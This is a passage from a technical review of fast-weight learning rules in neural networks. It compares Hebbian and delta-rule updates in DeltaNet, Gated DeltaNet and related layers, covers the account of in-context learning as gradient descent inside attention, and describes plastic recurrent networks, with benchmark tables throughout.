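| RetNet (constant λ), Mamba2 (λ computed from the token) | λW + vkᵀ | −vᵀWk + ½(1 − λ)‖W‖² |
| mLSTM | λW + βvkᵀ | −βvᵀWk + ½(1 − λ)‖W‖² |
| OjaNet | W + βv(k − Wᵀv)ᵀ | −vᵀWk + ½‖Wᵀv‖² |
| DeltaNet | W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ | ½‖v − Wk‖² |
| Gated DeltaNet | λW + β(v − λWk)kᵀ | ‖v − λWk‖²/(2λ) + (1 − λ)‖W‖²/(2β) |

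Decay appears in the losses as a penalty on large weights, as it does in ordinary regularised training. OjaNet uses a 1982 rule that limits Hebbian weight growth without measuring an error in the value, and it did worse than DeltaNet on some sequence tasks.

The best rule depends on the task. Irie and Gershman advise trying DeltaNet both with and without the gate, because the gate showed its advantage in language modelling, and they found that its decay hurt performance in some game environments.

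### Additive and delta updates compared

Schlag and colleagues changed almost nothing but the update rule. In a toy task, the network read 40 pairs drawn from 20 keys and 20 values, so keys recurred with new values, and it had to return the latest value for a key. It learned the task with the delta rule but not with the additive rule. They then trained language models on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word. With 40 million parameters, the delta rule lowered perplexity from 38.3 to 35.5, compared with 34.1 for a standard Transformer. With 90 million, it lowered perplexity from 33.0 to 31.5, compared with 29.6 for the Transformer. The delta rule therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap to the Transformer in the smaller model and less than half in the larger one.

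Those models started each segment of a few hundred words with an empty memory. When the researchers carried the fast weights over between segments, DeltaNet's perplexity was 29.4, while the additive model's rose above 260. A Transformer-XL, which keeps a window of earlier activity, had a perplexity of 65.5 with the same amount of memory. It needed eight times as much memory to come close to DeltaNet (30.1), and with 48 times as much it was clearly better (25.5).

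The additive model in that test could not forget, and a decay factor might have prevented its collapse. Yang and colleagues make a harder comparison, against gated linear attention (GLA), an additive model that computes separate decay rates for different parts of its matrix. The models below have 340 million parameters, and GLA and DeltaNet have fast-weight matrices of the same size. SWDE and FDA test whether a model can extract facts from web pages and PDF documents, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension. Some versions include a short convolution, which mixes each token's key, query and value with those of the tokens just before it.

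| Model | Perplexity | SWDE (%) | SQuAD (%) | FDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLA, no convolution | 28.65 | 18.6 | 27.2 | 8.1 |
| DeltaNet, no convolution | 29.08 | 24.6 | 26.9 | 4.5 |
| GLA, with convolution | 29.47 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 7.3 |
| DeltaNet, with convolution | 28.24 | 26.4 | 28.9 | 12.8 |
| Standard Transformer | 28.39 | 42.2 | 22.1 | 21.4 |

DeltaNet outperforms GLA on every measure with the convolution, but only on SWDE without it. The benefit of error correction thus depends on how the layer forms its keys, which fits the role of overlap in the worked example. Memory size matters too. At 1.3 billion parameters, DeltaNet still had the lower perplexity (16.87 against 17.25), but GLA, whose matrices were now twice as large, did better on SWDE and FDA and equally well on SQuAD.

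When models with and without the delta rule both have decay, they perform almost equally on general language tasks. In *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models*, Bonnet, Lohoff and colleagues (2026) trained a Gated DeltaNet and a model equivalent to Mamba2, both with 760 million parameters. The Gated DeltaNet had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text (19.06 against 19.96), but its average accuracy on seven language and common-sense tasks was 51.50%, against 51.53% for the other model.

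The differences between the rules are clearer on long texts. In *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 1.5 billion parameters on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, then tested whether they could retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. The surrounding text is a few repeated sentences in one version of the test and natural prose in another. The table shows the percentage of facts retrieved from texts of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

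| Model | Error term? | Repeated filler | Natural prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| mLSTM | No | 92.4, 41.6, 17.8 | 89.2, 49.4, 22.6 |
| Mamba-3 | No | 92.0, 59.0, 28.0 | 68.2, 27.0, 13.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 100, 100, 99.2 | 96.0, 45.6, 17.8 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Yes | 99.8, 99.0, 93.6 | 89.4, 35.4, 14.2 |

With repeated filler, the models with an error term hardly lose anything, while the other two forget most of the facts. As with the repeated pair in the worked example, the filler produces almost no error after its first few occurrences, so the delta rule writes almost nothing. Natural prose keeps bringing new content with partly overlapping keys, and there the error term gives no consistent advantage. These models also differ in their gates and normalisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the error term as cleanly as that of Schlag and colleagues, though it helps that several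 models of each kind follow the same pattern.

Hartl and colleagues wanted to reduce the damage that the delta rule does to older pairs. Their rule reads and corrects only one number, vᵀWk, which measures how strongly the memory already links the new key to the new value. The write then disturbs another stored pair only if both its key and its value overlap with the new ones. Their model had the best average on common-sense tasks, 59.7% against 58.1% for the next best, and retrieved more from natural prose at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. But with repeated filler it retrieved only 11.6% at 16,000 tokens. They attribute this to residue that builds up under recurring keys, since the rule no longer clears everything stored there.

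### Delta-rule layers in large language models

Delta-rule layers have moved from research into widely used models. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, released in 2025, uses Kimi Delta Attention, a Gated DeltaNet in which each dimension of the key has its own decay rate. Alibaba's Qwen team used Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3-Next in 2025 and in Qwen3.5 in 2026. These models use one layer of softmax attention for every three delta-rule layers. Only the attention layers keep a growing list of keys and values, so the list takes about a quarter of the usual memory. NVIDIA's Nemotron models instead combine attention with Mamba-2 layers, whose additive update does not correct errors.

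DeltaNet models can benefit from keeping some softmax attention. When Yang and colleagues replaced two layers of their 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet with standard attention, accuracy on SWDE rose from 49.5% to 71.0%, above the 66.6% of a pure Transformer. Their largest pure DeltaNet, with 3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, averaged 59.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for a Transformer trained the same way.

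*FG²-GDN* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares delta-rule layers using the three-to-one design. At 1.3 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention had almost the same average on RULER, a set of long-context tests, at 4,000 tokens (61.6% and 61.5%). Kimi Delta Attention led by 55.0% to 51.0% at 8,000 tokens and by 44.9% to 42.4% at 16,000. Its separate decay rates seem to help with longer texts, but Sun and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the difference may be chance. Their own variant, which also gives each dimension its own write strength, improved the averages further.

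None of this establishes that a mixed model learns from its context through the fast weights, because the softmax layers process the same text. Hartl and colleagues found a case in which the model relied on softmax attention instead. They combined five linear layers with one layer of softmax attention restricted to the latest 2,048 tokens, and repeated the test with repetitive filler. Gated DeltaNet alone had retrieved nearly every fact at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The mixed model retrieved 51.8%, 26.6% and 12.6%, almost exactly the share of the text that fitted into the attention window.

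The mixed model's fast weights were evidently capable of this task, but the model did not learn to rely on them, presumably because attention made nearby text easier to predict. On a set of real-world recall tasks with shorter texts, the same combination raised the average from 29.8% to 35.3%. Better results from a mixed model are therefore weak evidence that it learns in context through fast weights.

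### Testing the rules against animal learning

Another way to test whether a network learns by a certain rule is to look for the mistakes and side effects that the rule implies. Psychologists did this with animals for most of the twentieth century, and Qiao applied their methods to linear Transformers. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal learns from a pairing of cue and outcome in proportion to its surprise, the difference between the actual outcome and the expected one. If the key stands for the cues and the value for the outcome, their equation is the DeltaNet update. Linear attention corresponds to the older theory that animals associate whatever occurs together.

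The classic experiment for distinguishing the two theories is blocking. An animal first learns that a bell announces food. Then a bell and a light appear together, followed by food. The animal later responds only weakly to the light alone, because the bell already predicted the food and left little to learn. The delta rule predicts the same result, since its error depends on the combined prediction of all cues present. If the cues are orthogonal and the joint key is their sum, then after n pairings of the bell with food, the light can gain only (1 − β)ⁿ of the normal amount. With β = 0.5 and three pairings, the light gains an eighth of that amount, whereas under the Hebbian update it gains all of it.

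These predictions follow from the equations, so testing them requires a trained network, whose slow weights might produce keys and values that hide the effect. Qiao trained small models of one or two layers to recall associations from their input, without showing them any conditioning experiments, and then ran the experiments in their context. On a scale where 0 means no blocking, single-layer models scored 0.084 with the delta rule and 0.002 with the Hebbian update. A second test, which combined the blocked cue with another cue, gave 0.103 for the delta rule and 0.017 for the Hebbian update. Softmax attention scored 0.014. The difference is in the predicted direction in both tests, but it is modest, and its size depends on the measure. With dense, overlapping cues, the first measure showed no blocking in any model.

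Extinction, in which the cue appears repeatedly without the outcome, gave a much larger effect. Omitting the outcome amounts to writing a value of zero. The Hebbian update therefore adds only zeros, whereas the delta rule computes an error from the old value and removes it. In the trained one-layer models, extinction removed 96% of the response under the delta rule and none under the Hebbian update. A purely additive layer therefore cannot unlearn an association in context from examples that merely lack the expected outcome.

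Unlike either rule, animals often recover an extinguished response after a pause, a sign that they had suppressed the old memory instead of erasing it. Qiao found no such recovery in 60 trained models, where the largest average rise in any setting was 0.29% of the original response. An apparent recovery of 8% in two-layer DeltaNets disappeared once the test included a cue the model had never seen and used only text positions covered in training. The delta rule overwrites the old memory, so it also shows no savings, the faster relearning of something once known.

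Qiao also tried to improve the rule with a later theory, by John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall, in which learning is faster for cues with surprising histories. The new layer kept a record of past errors for each feature of the key and, when tested in isolation, updated unreliable cues 1.75 times as strongly as reliable ones. But on a task designed to reward this, it scored 75.5%, while plain DeltaNet scored 75.9%. Training had almost switched off the new mechanism. A layer that can run a better learning rule will not necessarily use it, because the outer loop determines how much of the rule remains after training.

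## Attention trained on regression: gradient descent in the forward pass

DeltaNet performs gradient steps because its designers built the delta rule into the layer. Ordinary attention lacks this rule, but training could still produce slow weights that generate keys and values with the same effect. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, using tasks simple enough that they could compare the trained weights with a solution worked out by hand.

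### One attention layer, one gradient step

The task is linear regression, where each target is the dot product of an input and a vector of hidden weights. In each episode, the network receives ten examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and has to predict the target for a new input x. Each input is a list of ten random numbers between −1 and 1. The hidden weights are different in every episode, so the slow weights cannot memorise them.

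One way to solve the task is to start from a linear model W₀ and take a gradient step on the mean squared error over the N examples, which changes the model by

ΔW = (η/N) · the sum of (yᵢ − W₀xᵢ)xᵢᵀ over all examples

Von Oswald and colleagues found matrices that make one linear attention layer do exactly this. Each example is a single token that stacks the input on top of the target. The query token holds x, with −W₀x in place of the target. In the table, a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix, and I is an identity matrix.

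| Vector | Slow weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Key of example i | [I 0; 0 0] | (xᵢ, 0) |
| Query | [I 0; 0 0] | (x, 0) |
| Value of example i | [0 0; W₀ −I] | (0, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ) |

The value is therefore the prediction error of the starting model, with its sign reversed. Linear attention multiplies each value by the dot product xᵢ · x and adds up the results. A final matrix scales the sum by η/N, and the layer adds it to the query token. The target entry of that token changes by

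(η/N) · the sum of (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x) = −ΔWx

It started at −W₀x, so it is now −(W₀ + ΔW)x. Reversing the sign gives the updated linear model's prediction. In fast-weight terms, the layer has accumulated the matrix −ΔW and multiplied it by x.

### Why the first step is also Hebbian

The hidden weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so the best starting model is W₀ = 0. Its prediction is always zero, the error for each example is just the target, and the gradient step becomes

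ΔW = (η/N)(y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + y_Nx_Nᵀ)

A gradient descent step from W = 0 gives the Hebbian sum, with the inputs as keys and the targets as values, because the delta rule's extra term, Wk, is zero. In this setting the two rules are the same calculation, so measuring the layer's behaviour cannot show which one it uses. Statisticians would call this calculation kernel smoothing, which predicts a sum of known targets weighted by similarity. Von Oswald and colleagues point out this equivalence.

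The rules first give different results at the second step. In the earlier two-key example, the memory should return 1 for the key (1, 0) and −1 for the key (0.6, 0.8). The table shows what it returns if each step uses both pairs at once, with a step size of 1 for each pair.

| Steps | Hebbian: first key, second key | Gradient descent: first key, second key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, −0.4 | 0.4, −0.4 |
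| 2 | 0.8, −0.8 | 0.64, −0.64 |
| 3 | 1.2, −1.2 | 0.78, −0.78 |
| Very many | Grows without limit | 1, −1 |

DeltaNet gave different numbers for this example because it takes a separate step for each pair, so its second step starts from weights that the first step changed. The match therefore requires all errors to be computed from the same starting weights, as they are in von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

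It also requires the fast weights to form a single layer. With another layer above W, even the first gradient step on W depends on the weights in that layer, whereas a Hebbian update does not.

### Whether training finds this solution

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression tasks and compared it with one gradient step from W₀ = 0. They chose the step size that worked best across 10,000 tasks and ran the comparison on another 10,000.

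The trained layer's loss fell to about 0.2, the same as for the gradient step, and their predictions were nearly identical. The researchers also compared sensitivities, meaning how much each prediction changes when each entry of the query changes. For a linear model, the sensitivities are the learned weights, so this test compares what the two methods learned from the examples. The cosine similarity between the two sets of sensitivities rose to almost 1 during training.

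Different algorithms can produce similar models, so the researchers also examined the slow weights. After they corrected for an arbitrary scale factor, the trained matrices looked the same as the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss as either. When the inputs came from a wider range than in training, the errors of the trained layer and gradient descent rose together. When the researchers applied the layer up to 50 times, it diverged, as did repeated gradient descent with the same step size. Scaling each update by 0.75 made the loss fall steadily for both.

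This is strong evidence about what the layer computes, but the architecture allowed few alternatives. Each example can affect a linear attention layer's prediction only through a product that contains the example twice and the query once. Since the tasks treat all input dimensions alike, the useful product is yᵢ(xᵢ · x), and training determines little beyond the step size. Even after training on a small, fixed set of tasks, the layer closely matches gradient descent, which von Oswald and colleagues likewise attribute to a strong built-in bias of the layer.

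One step of gradient descent is also a weak learner. Ten noiseless examples are enough to determine ten hidden weights exactly, but on these tasks one step, even at the best step size, leaves about half the squared error of always predicting zero.

Trained attention matched gradient descent less closely when it used standard Transformer components. One softmax head could not reach the loss of a gradient step. For small scores s, the exponential is roughly 1 + s, so softmax attention behaves like linear attention plus an unwanted constant. A second head can subtract the constant, and trained two-head layers learned opposing weights consistent with this. These layers came much closer to gradient descent but still had difficulty matching its loss. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, also reduced both accuracy and similarity to gradient descent.

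Another simplification was to put each input and its target in one token. In text, a question and its answer are separate tokens, so a network first has to bring them together. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, and it matched one gradient step, not two. Shortly before its loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token came to depend on the next token, which suggests this layer had learned to copy targets next to their inputs. Training took about ten times as long and succeeded only with softmax in the first layer. Sharp attention appears to help assemble the examples, while nearly linear attention suits the learning step after it.

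### How several layers take several steps

The layer in the construction updates the example tokens as well as the query. It replaces each target yᵢ with yᵢ − ΔWxᵢ, the residual after the first step. In the two-key example, the targets 1 and −1 become 0.6 and −0.6. The next layer computes a Hebbian sum from these residuals, which is the second gradient step.

Each layer therefore writes additively and never reads its own memory to compute an error. The error comes from the corrected targets that each layer passes to the next. This network makes corrections from layer to layer, while DeltaNet makes them from token to token within one layer. Each layer builds its own fast-weight matrix, so no single matrix improves over time.

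When von Oswald and colleagues trained deeper linear attention networks, most of them did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. The researchers explained the advantage by a variant they call GD++, in which each layer also changes the inputs:

xⱼ → (I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ

Here X is the matrix whose columns are the example inputs. The step size must be small enough to avoid overshooting in directions where XXᵀ has large eigenvalues, which makes progress slow in the other directions. The transformation changes each eigenvalue λ to λ(1 − γλ)², which shrinks large eigenvalues much more than small ones. With 25 examples per task, trained networks used a γ of about 0.099. The researchers report eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.7 across such tasks, a ratio of about 80. According to the formula, the transformation reduces this ratio to about 16, so one step size suits all directions better.

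Two layers with shared weights matched two steps of GD++ in loss, in sensitivities and on unfamiliar inputs, and averaging their weights with the constructed ones again did not hurt performance. The evidence is weaker for five layers with separate weights. Their outputs matched GD++ only after the researchers tuned a step size and a γ for every layer, ten numbers in all, and averaging the weights increased the loss. The five-layer result therefore shows close agreement in behaviour, but lacks the support from comparing weights that made the single-layer result convincing.

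Adding an MLP extends the account to curves. In one experiment, each task was a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase, and the network saw ten points from it. The MLP turned each point into features, which an attention layer then processed. The network's predictions before and after the attention layer closely resembled those of an MLP before and after one gradient step on its output layer. Only a linear model on top of fixed features changes within the episode, so this case does not distinguish the Hebbian and gradient rules either.

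### Learning to predict a sequence

In the regression experiments, training directly rewarded the network for learning from examples. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) moved closer to language modelling by training networks to predict the next item in sequences of vectors. In the simplest case, each sequence has its own random matrix, and each vector is the previous one multiplied by that matrix, plus some noise. Every two consecutive vectors form an input and its target, so a network can build its own set of examples from the sequence.

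Hubinger and colleagues coined the term mesa-optimization for an optimization process that training creates inside a model. In this case, the process fits a small linear model to the sequence so far.

A single linear attention layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. For deeper networks, the researchers proposed a method that leaves the targets alone and corrects the query. The best linear model in the least-squares sense, with a little regularisation, is

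W = (VKᵀ)(KKᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹

where K holds the keys, V holds the values and 1/λ sets the strength of the regularisation. The first factor, VKᵀ, is the Hebbian sum. The second can act on the query before the layer reads the memory, and a stack of linear attention layers can approximate it step by step.

In the two-key example, the Hebbian matrix is (0.4, −0.8), and reading it with the key (1, 0) returns 0.4 instead of the correct value, 1. Without regularisation, the second factor turns that query into (1, −0.75), and the same matrix then returns 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. A network can thus make the predictions of a fully trained linear model while its memory remains a plain Hebbian sum, so accurate predictions alone don't show which rule wrote the memory.

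To look for this method in trained networks, the researchers used probes, which are simple linear decoders that try to read a given quantity from a layer's activity. Both the next vector and the corrected query became easier to decode in later layers and with longer contexts. The prediction error of networks with k attention layers closely followed that of k steps of the proposed method, even though the researchers had tuned those steps to minimize error rather than to match the networks. For linear attention networks, they found a formula with 16 parameters per head in each layer that could replace the original 3,200 with almost no loss, but they could not map it exactly onto the proposed method.

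Standard Transformers with seven layers, softmax and MLPs gave similar results. Their first layer joined neighbouring vectors into pairs. When the vectors had enough dimensions, replacing any one of the later softmax layers with a linear one hardly changed the loss, but this was not true of the first layer.

This result counts against the rival explanation that induction heads solve these tasks. An induction head is a two-layer circuit, found in language models, that looks for earlier tokens similar to the current one and predicts what followed them. Its first step also pairs neighbouring tokens, but its second needs sharp, highly nonlinear attention. In a direct comparison, similarity-based prediction got worse as the number of dimensions grew, while least squares was hardly affected.

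The researchers also built a "mesa-layer", which computes the least-squares solution exactly after every token. One softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer did better than the seven-layer Transformers. This shows that least squares suits the tasks, but it doesn't show that the seven-layer Transformers work the same way.

After training on sequences alone, the Transformers could learn regression tasks from examples in their input, though not optimally. They had learned to pair every vector with the next one, so they also paired each target with the unrelated input that followed it. Because of these false pairs, predictions got slightly worse before they improved. Fine-tuning a separator token between the examples reduced the problem. Large language models sometimes show the same early decline, so the mechanism has some relevance beyond these tasks.

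### Classification and faster algorithms

Most of this early theory concerned regression with linear attention. Zhang and Cao (2026) extended it to softmax attention and to labels of 1 and −1 in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*. An extra token holds the current estimate θ of the weights that separate the two classes. Attention gives example i the score −yᵢ(θ · xᵢ), which is high if θ puts the example on the wrong side. With s₁ to s_N as the softmax of these scores, the layer updates the estimate to

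θ + α(s₁y₁x₁ + s₂y₂x₂ + … + s_Ny_Nx_N)

For an exponential loss, the sum in brackets is exactly the negative gradient divided by the loss. Dividing by the loss keeps the steps from becoming tiny as the fit improves. The softmax performs this division, although it was a source of error in the regression construction. If θ starts at zero, all examples have equal weight and the first step is the average of yᵢxᵢ. So the Hebbian sum and the first gradient step coincide in classification too, and the rules differ once the layer gives more weight to difficult examples.

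Zhang and Cao proved that L such layers perform L steps exactly. They also proved that training finds such a layer, under narrower conditions: a single attention layer without an MLP, random Gaussian inputs, many examples, and a teacher that performs one step of ordinary gradient descent. The layer learns normalised gradient descent even though its teacher uses the ordinary version. Applying the trained layer repeatedly gives an accurate classifier for a wide range of input distributions.

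In the experiments, the repeated layer stayed close to normalised gradient descent and did better than plain gradient descent. Networks of 5, 10 and 20 repeated layers learned from the correct weights without a teacher, a kind of training the proof does not cover. They also improved with depth, and the 20-layer network developed the predicted weight pattern.

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) introduced a regression task in which the transformer has to output the weights of the linear model. In most earlier studies, the model had to output only the query's target. The transformer uses chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps and reading them back as input. Each step is a new estimate of the weights, so the result of learning is visible in the tokens.

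Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, asked whether such a model can improve on its teacher. They first trained it to imitate gradient descent, then replaced the teacher's estimates with the true weights as the target for every step. The model changed to something close to the heavy-ball method, which adds momentum to each step:

w(t+1) = w(t) − αₜg(t) + βₜ(w(t) − w(t−1))

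Here g is the gradient, and the last term continues the previous movement. The model learned this method without demonstrations from a teacher. Cai and Cao proved that the model's later estimates approach those the best heavy-ball method reaches one step earlier. The proof assumes linear attention, a special starting point, one frozen block of weights and very large problems.

Their experiments dropped the special starting point and the frozen block. With 24 steps and inputs of 12 or 16 dimensions, the model closely matched a well-tuned heavy-ball method. Without position markers on the steps, it performed about as well as gradient descent, probably because nothing distinguished the latest estimate from the one before. Training on the true weights from the start was unstable. Cai and Cao compare their two stages to pretraining and reinforcement learning but warn that their analysis does not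 directly apply to either.

### From synthetic tasks to language models

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues proposed the broad hypothesis that when Transformers learn to predict sequences, their in-context learning is gradient descent on a loss built from the context. They expected their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process. The evidence still falls well short of the hypothesis, and tests on pretrained language models are a separate line of research.

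In all these synthetic tasks, every example comes with its target, or the next item in the sequence provides it. A language model's prompt may instead contain instructions, unlabelled text or a single correct answer after a long passage, and it is less clear what error a layer would compute from these. The synthetic tasks also have a simple hidden rule that is new in every episode, whereas a language model can often use the examples just to identify a task that appeared many times in its training.

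The learning steps described above average over all examples, but much of language also requires attention to focus on a single token and retrieve it, as when repeating a name from earlier in the text. A large model has enough heads to do both, so finding gradient-like averaging in some layers would not establish that it accounts for in-context learning in general.

The most serious difficulty is that other algorithms can make the same predictions. On noisy linear tasks, regularised least squares is the best Bayesian estimate, so any sufficiently good learner will agree with it, however it computes the answer. Zhang and Cao cite constructions in which Transformers perform ridge regression, the lasso (a form of regression that favours weights of exactly zero) and other methods. Comparisons of weights and of errors on unfamiliar inputs are therefore stronger evidence for gradient descent than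 matching loss curves. These comparisons are most complete for a single linear layer, where gradient descent and the Hebbian sum are the same.

Prompts with repeated examples would give a more informative test. Like the Hebbian sum, a single gradient step from zero counts an example every time it appears. But if a linear model can fit all the examples exactly, gradient descent run to convergence gives the same answer as if each example had appeared once. Random regression data almost never contain repeats, so a close match on such data is weak evidence of how a model would handle a repetitive prompt.

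## Plastic recurrent networks: the first direct comparison of the two rules

On regression problems, the first gradient step from zero is also a Hebbian sum, so matching that step closely doesn't show which rule a network uses. Duan and colleagues instead built each rule into the same recurrent network and compared the two on four tasks. Their design extends earlier work that made Hebbian learning trainable by backpropagation.

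### Differentiable plasticity

In Ba and colleagues' network, every fast weight followed the same rule, with a step size and decay rate set by hand. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, let training determine how plastic each connection is. The total weight from unit i to unit j is

wᵢⱼ + αᵢⱼHᵢⱼ(t)

where w is a slow weight and H is a fast one, which starts each episode at zero. H is a running average of the product of the activities x at the two ends:

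Hᵢⱼ(t+1) = (1 − η)Hᵢⱼ(t) + ηxᵢ(t−1)xⱼ(t)

The outer loop trains w, α and a single η for the whole network. A connection with α = 0 is fixed, and one with a negative α weakens when the units it connects are active together.

In one test, the network saw five random patterns of 1,000 bits and then had to complete one of them from half its bits. After about 200 training episodes, it got fewer than 1% of the bits wrong. In a much easier version, with two patterns of 50 bits, a plastic network with 51 units reached a mean error below 0.01 within 2,000 episodes. An LSTM with 2,050 units took about 500,000 episodes and still made mistakes. Hebbian networks have an advantage here, since Hopfield showed in 1982 that hand-designed ones can do this task. The plastic network was worse at completing photographs and at learning where a reward was in a maze when all connections shared a single α instead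 of having separate values.

Because H uses the receiving unit's activity, the update can store a new association only if something other than the plastic connections drives that unit. In the pattern task, the input sets the activities directly. For a test on handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, Miconi and colleagues fed each example's label into the output layer so the update linked image features to the right class. The network had only 320 plastic connections and, given one example from each of five classes, classified 98.3% of new images correctly. MAML, which adapts to a new task by taking gradient steps on the labelled examples, had scored 98.7%.

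*Backpropamine* (Miconi, Rawal et al., 2020) replaced the constant η with a signal M(t), which the network computes at each step and which can be negative. In the paper's first task, one of four cues was the target for the episode. The network saw two cues, answered whether the target was one of them, and received a reward of 1 or −1. Networks with the signal learned the task, while plastic networks without it and non-plastic networks failed.

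In a second version, each connection keeps a fading record of recent activity products, called an eligibility trace, and M(t) sets how much of it enters the fast weight. A reward can then act on activity from several steps earlier. The benefit for language modelling was small. On a standard set of news text, an LSTM's perplexity fell from 104.26 to 103.80 with plasticity alone, to 102.65 with M(t) and to 102.48 with eligibility traces.

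### Two rules in one network

Duan and colleagues' network has an encoder, a recurrent layer and a linear output layer. All three are plastic, except in image classification, where the encoder is a convolutional network with fixed weights. Both rules share the update given earlier: at each step, the fast weights w keep a share 1 − η(t) of their content and gain η(t) α ∘ Δw(t). The learning rates α start at random values between −1 and 1. The neuromodulation signal η(t) acts as a gate, and its formula is

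η(t) = η₀ · sigmoid(s) · min(1, max_norm/‖δ‖)

where s is one of the network's outputs and the sigmoid function maps it to a number between 0 and 1. The vector δ lists the raw changes Δw in all plastic layers. In the experiments, η₀ is 0.2 and max_norm is 1. If the length of δ exceeds 1, the last factor shrinks the gate, so η(t) times that length never exceeds 0.2. Because the gate also controls decay, a large raw change causes less forgetting as well.

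The rules differ in Δw. If p is a layer's input and q its output, then

Hebbian: Δw = qpᵀ

Gradient-based: Δw = gpᵀ

Here g is the gradient of an internal loss with respect to the layer's output, before any nonlinearity. The loss is a weighted average of the network's n squared outputs:

L(t) = (1/n)(c₁²o₁² + c₂²o₂² + … + cₙ²oₙ²)

The outputs o are the prediction, the gate signal s and four extra numbers that give the network more control over this loss. The outer loop trains the weights c.

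Neither rule compares the prediction with a label, and the network doesn't consistently reduce L(t). The update adds the gradient, so connections with a positive α change in the direction that increases L(t), while those with a negative α change in the direction that decreases it. L(t) mainly serves to send a signal from the outputs to the layers below.

In the output layer, the gradient rule is also Hebbian, and it multiplies output i by the constant 2cᵢ²/n. On regression tasks, n is 6 and c starts at 1, so the constant starts at 1/3. The trained rates α can absorb this constant, so the two rules are almost the same in that layer. In the recurrent layer and the encoder, the gradient rule backpropagates through the layers at the current step, but not to earlier steps.

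The comparison is slightly uneven in two ways. The gradient rule also changes the biases (the constants that each layer adds to its output), and the four extra outputs have no effect on Hebbian updates.

The rates α nearly double the number of trained parameters, so Duan and colleagues equalised the parameters by giving the non-plastic networks 1.5 times as many hidden units. The plastic networks still had more memory. One with 256 hidden units has 65,536 fast weights in its recurrent matrix alone, while the non-plastic version can carry information forward only in the activities of its 384 hidden units. The extra memory may therefore explain an advantage over the non-plastic network, but it cannot explain a difference between the two rules.

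### Memory tasks and image classification

In the copying task, the network receives a list of random numbers between −1 and 1 and has to reproduce it after a delay. With long delays, non-plastic networks typically stayed at chance, while networks with either rule remembered the numbers. In the cue-reward task, the network sees random cues with their rewards and then has to recall each cue's reward. The two rules did about equally well, though the gradient rule seemed to work better in LSTMs.

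In one-shot image classification, the network sees one labelled image from each of five classes and then classifies a new image, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. The table shows the network's accuracy on two sets of photographs when it uses a small image encoder.

| Network | Plasticity | CIFAR-FS (%) | miniImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | None | 39.9 | 44.1 |
| Plain recurrent | Hebbian | 55.5 | 49.8 |
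| Plain recurrent | Gradient | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| LSTM | None | 49.9 | 46.8 |
| LSTM | Hebbian | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| LSTM | Gradient | 50.5 | 47.0 |

Plasticity raised the plain network's accuracy on CIFAR-FS by 15.6 points with Hebbian updates and 11.3 with gradient updates, but it hardly changed the LSTM's. Duan and colleagues suggest that fast weights do a similar job to the LSTM's memory cells, which can hold information over many steps. With a larger image encoder, the Hebbian rule was still more accurate on CIFAR-FS (59.6% against 52.8%), but the two rules were about equally accurate on miniImageNet (50.4% and 50.5%). With the same encoder, a classification method that compares each new image with the average of each class reached 72.2% on CIFAR-FS and 59.3% on miniImageNet.

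The non-plastic networks could also fit the training classes, but they did worse than the plastic ones on new classes, so plasticity helped the networks generalise as well as store more.

### Few-shot regression

In the regression task, each episode has its own random function, either linear with 12 inputs or a small MLP with 6. The network receives 10 or 20 examples with slightly noisy answers, followed by 20 queries. The table shows the mean squared error.

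| Network | Plasticity | Linear, 10 examples | Linear, 20 | MLP, 10 | MLP, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | None | 0.605 | 0.469 | 0.465 | 0.383 |
| Plain recurrent | Hebbian | 0.378 | 0.200 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| Plain recurrent | Gradient | 0.301 | 0.108 | 0.142 | 0.036 |
| LSTM | None | 0.605 | 0.402 | 0.241 | 0.087 |
| LSTM | Hebbian | 0.446 | 0.229 | 0.282 | 0.112 |
| LSTM | Gradient | 0.300 | 0.107 | 0.142 | 0.036 |

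The gradient rule had the lowest error in every column, and its results were nearly the same in both kinds of network. In LSTMs, Hebbian updates led to higher error on MLP functions than no plasticity did.

These errors are averages over the whole episode, including the steps where the input contains the answer. The functions are scaled to a variance of 1, so a network that repeated the given answers and predicted zero for every query would have an average error of about 0.67 with 10 examples and 0.5 with 20. By that standard, the plain non-plastic network learned very little about the linear functions. If the plain networks repeated the given answers almost exactly, their errors on the queries alone were as follows.

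| Plasticity | Linear, 10 examples | Linear, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Hebbian | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.21 |

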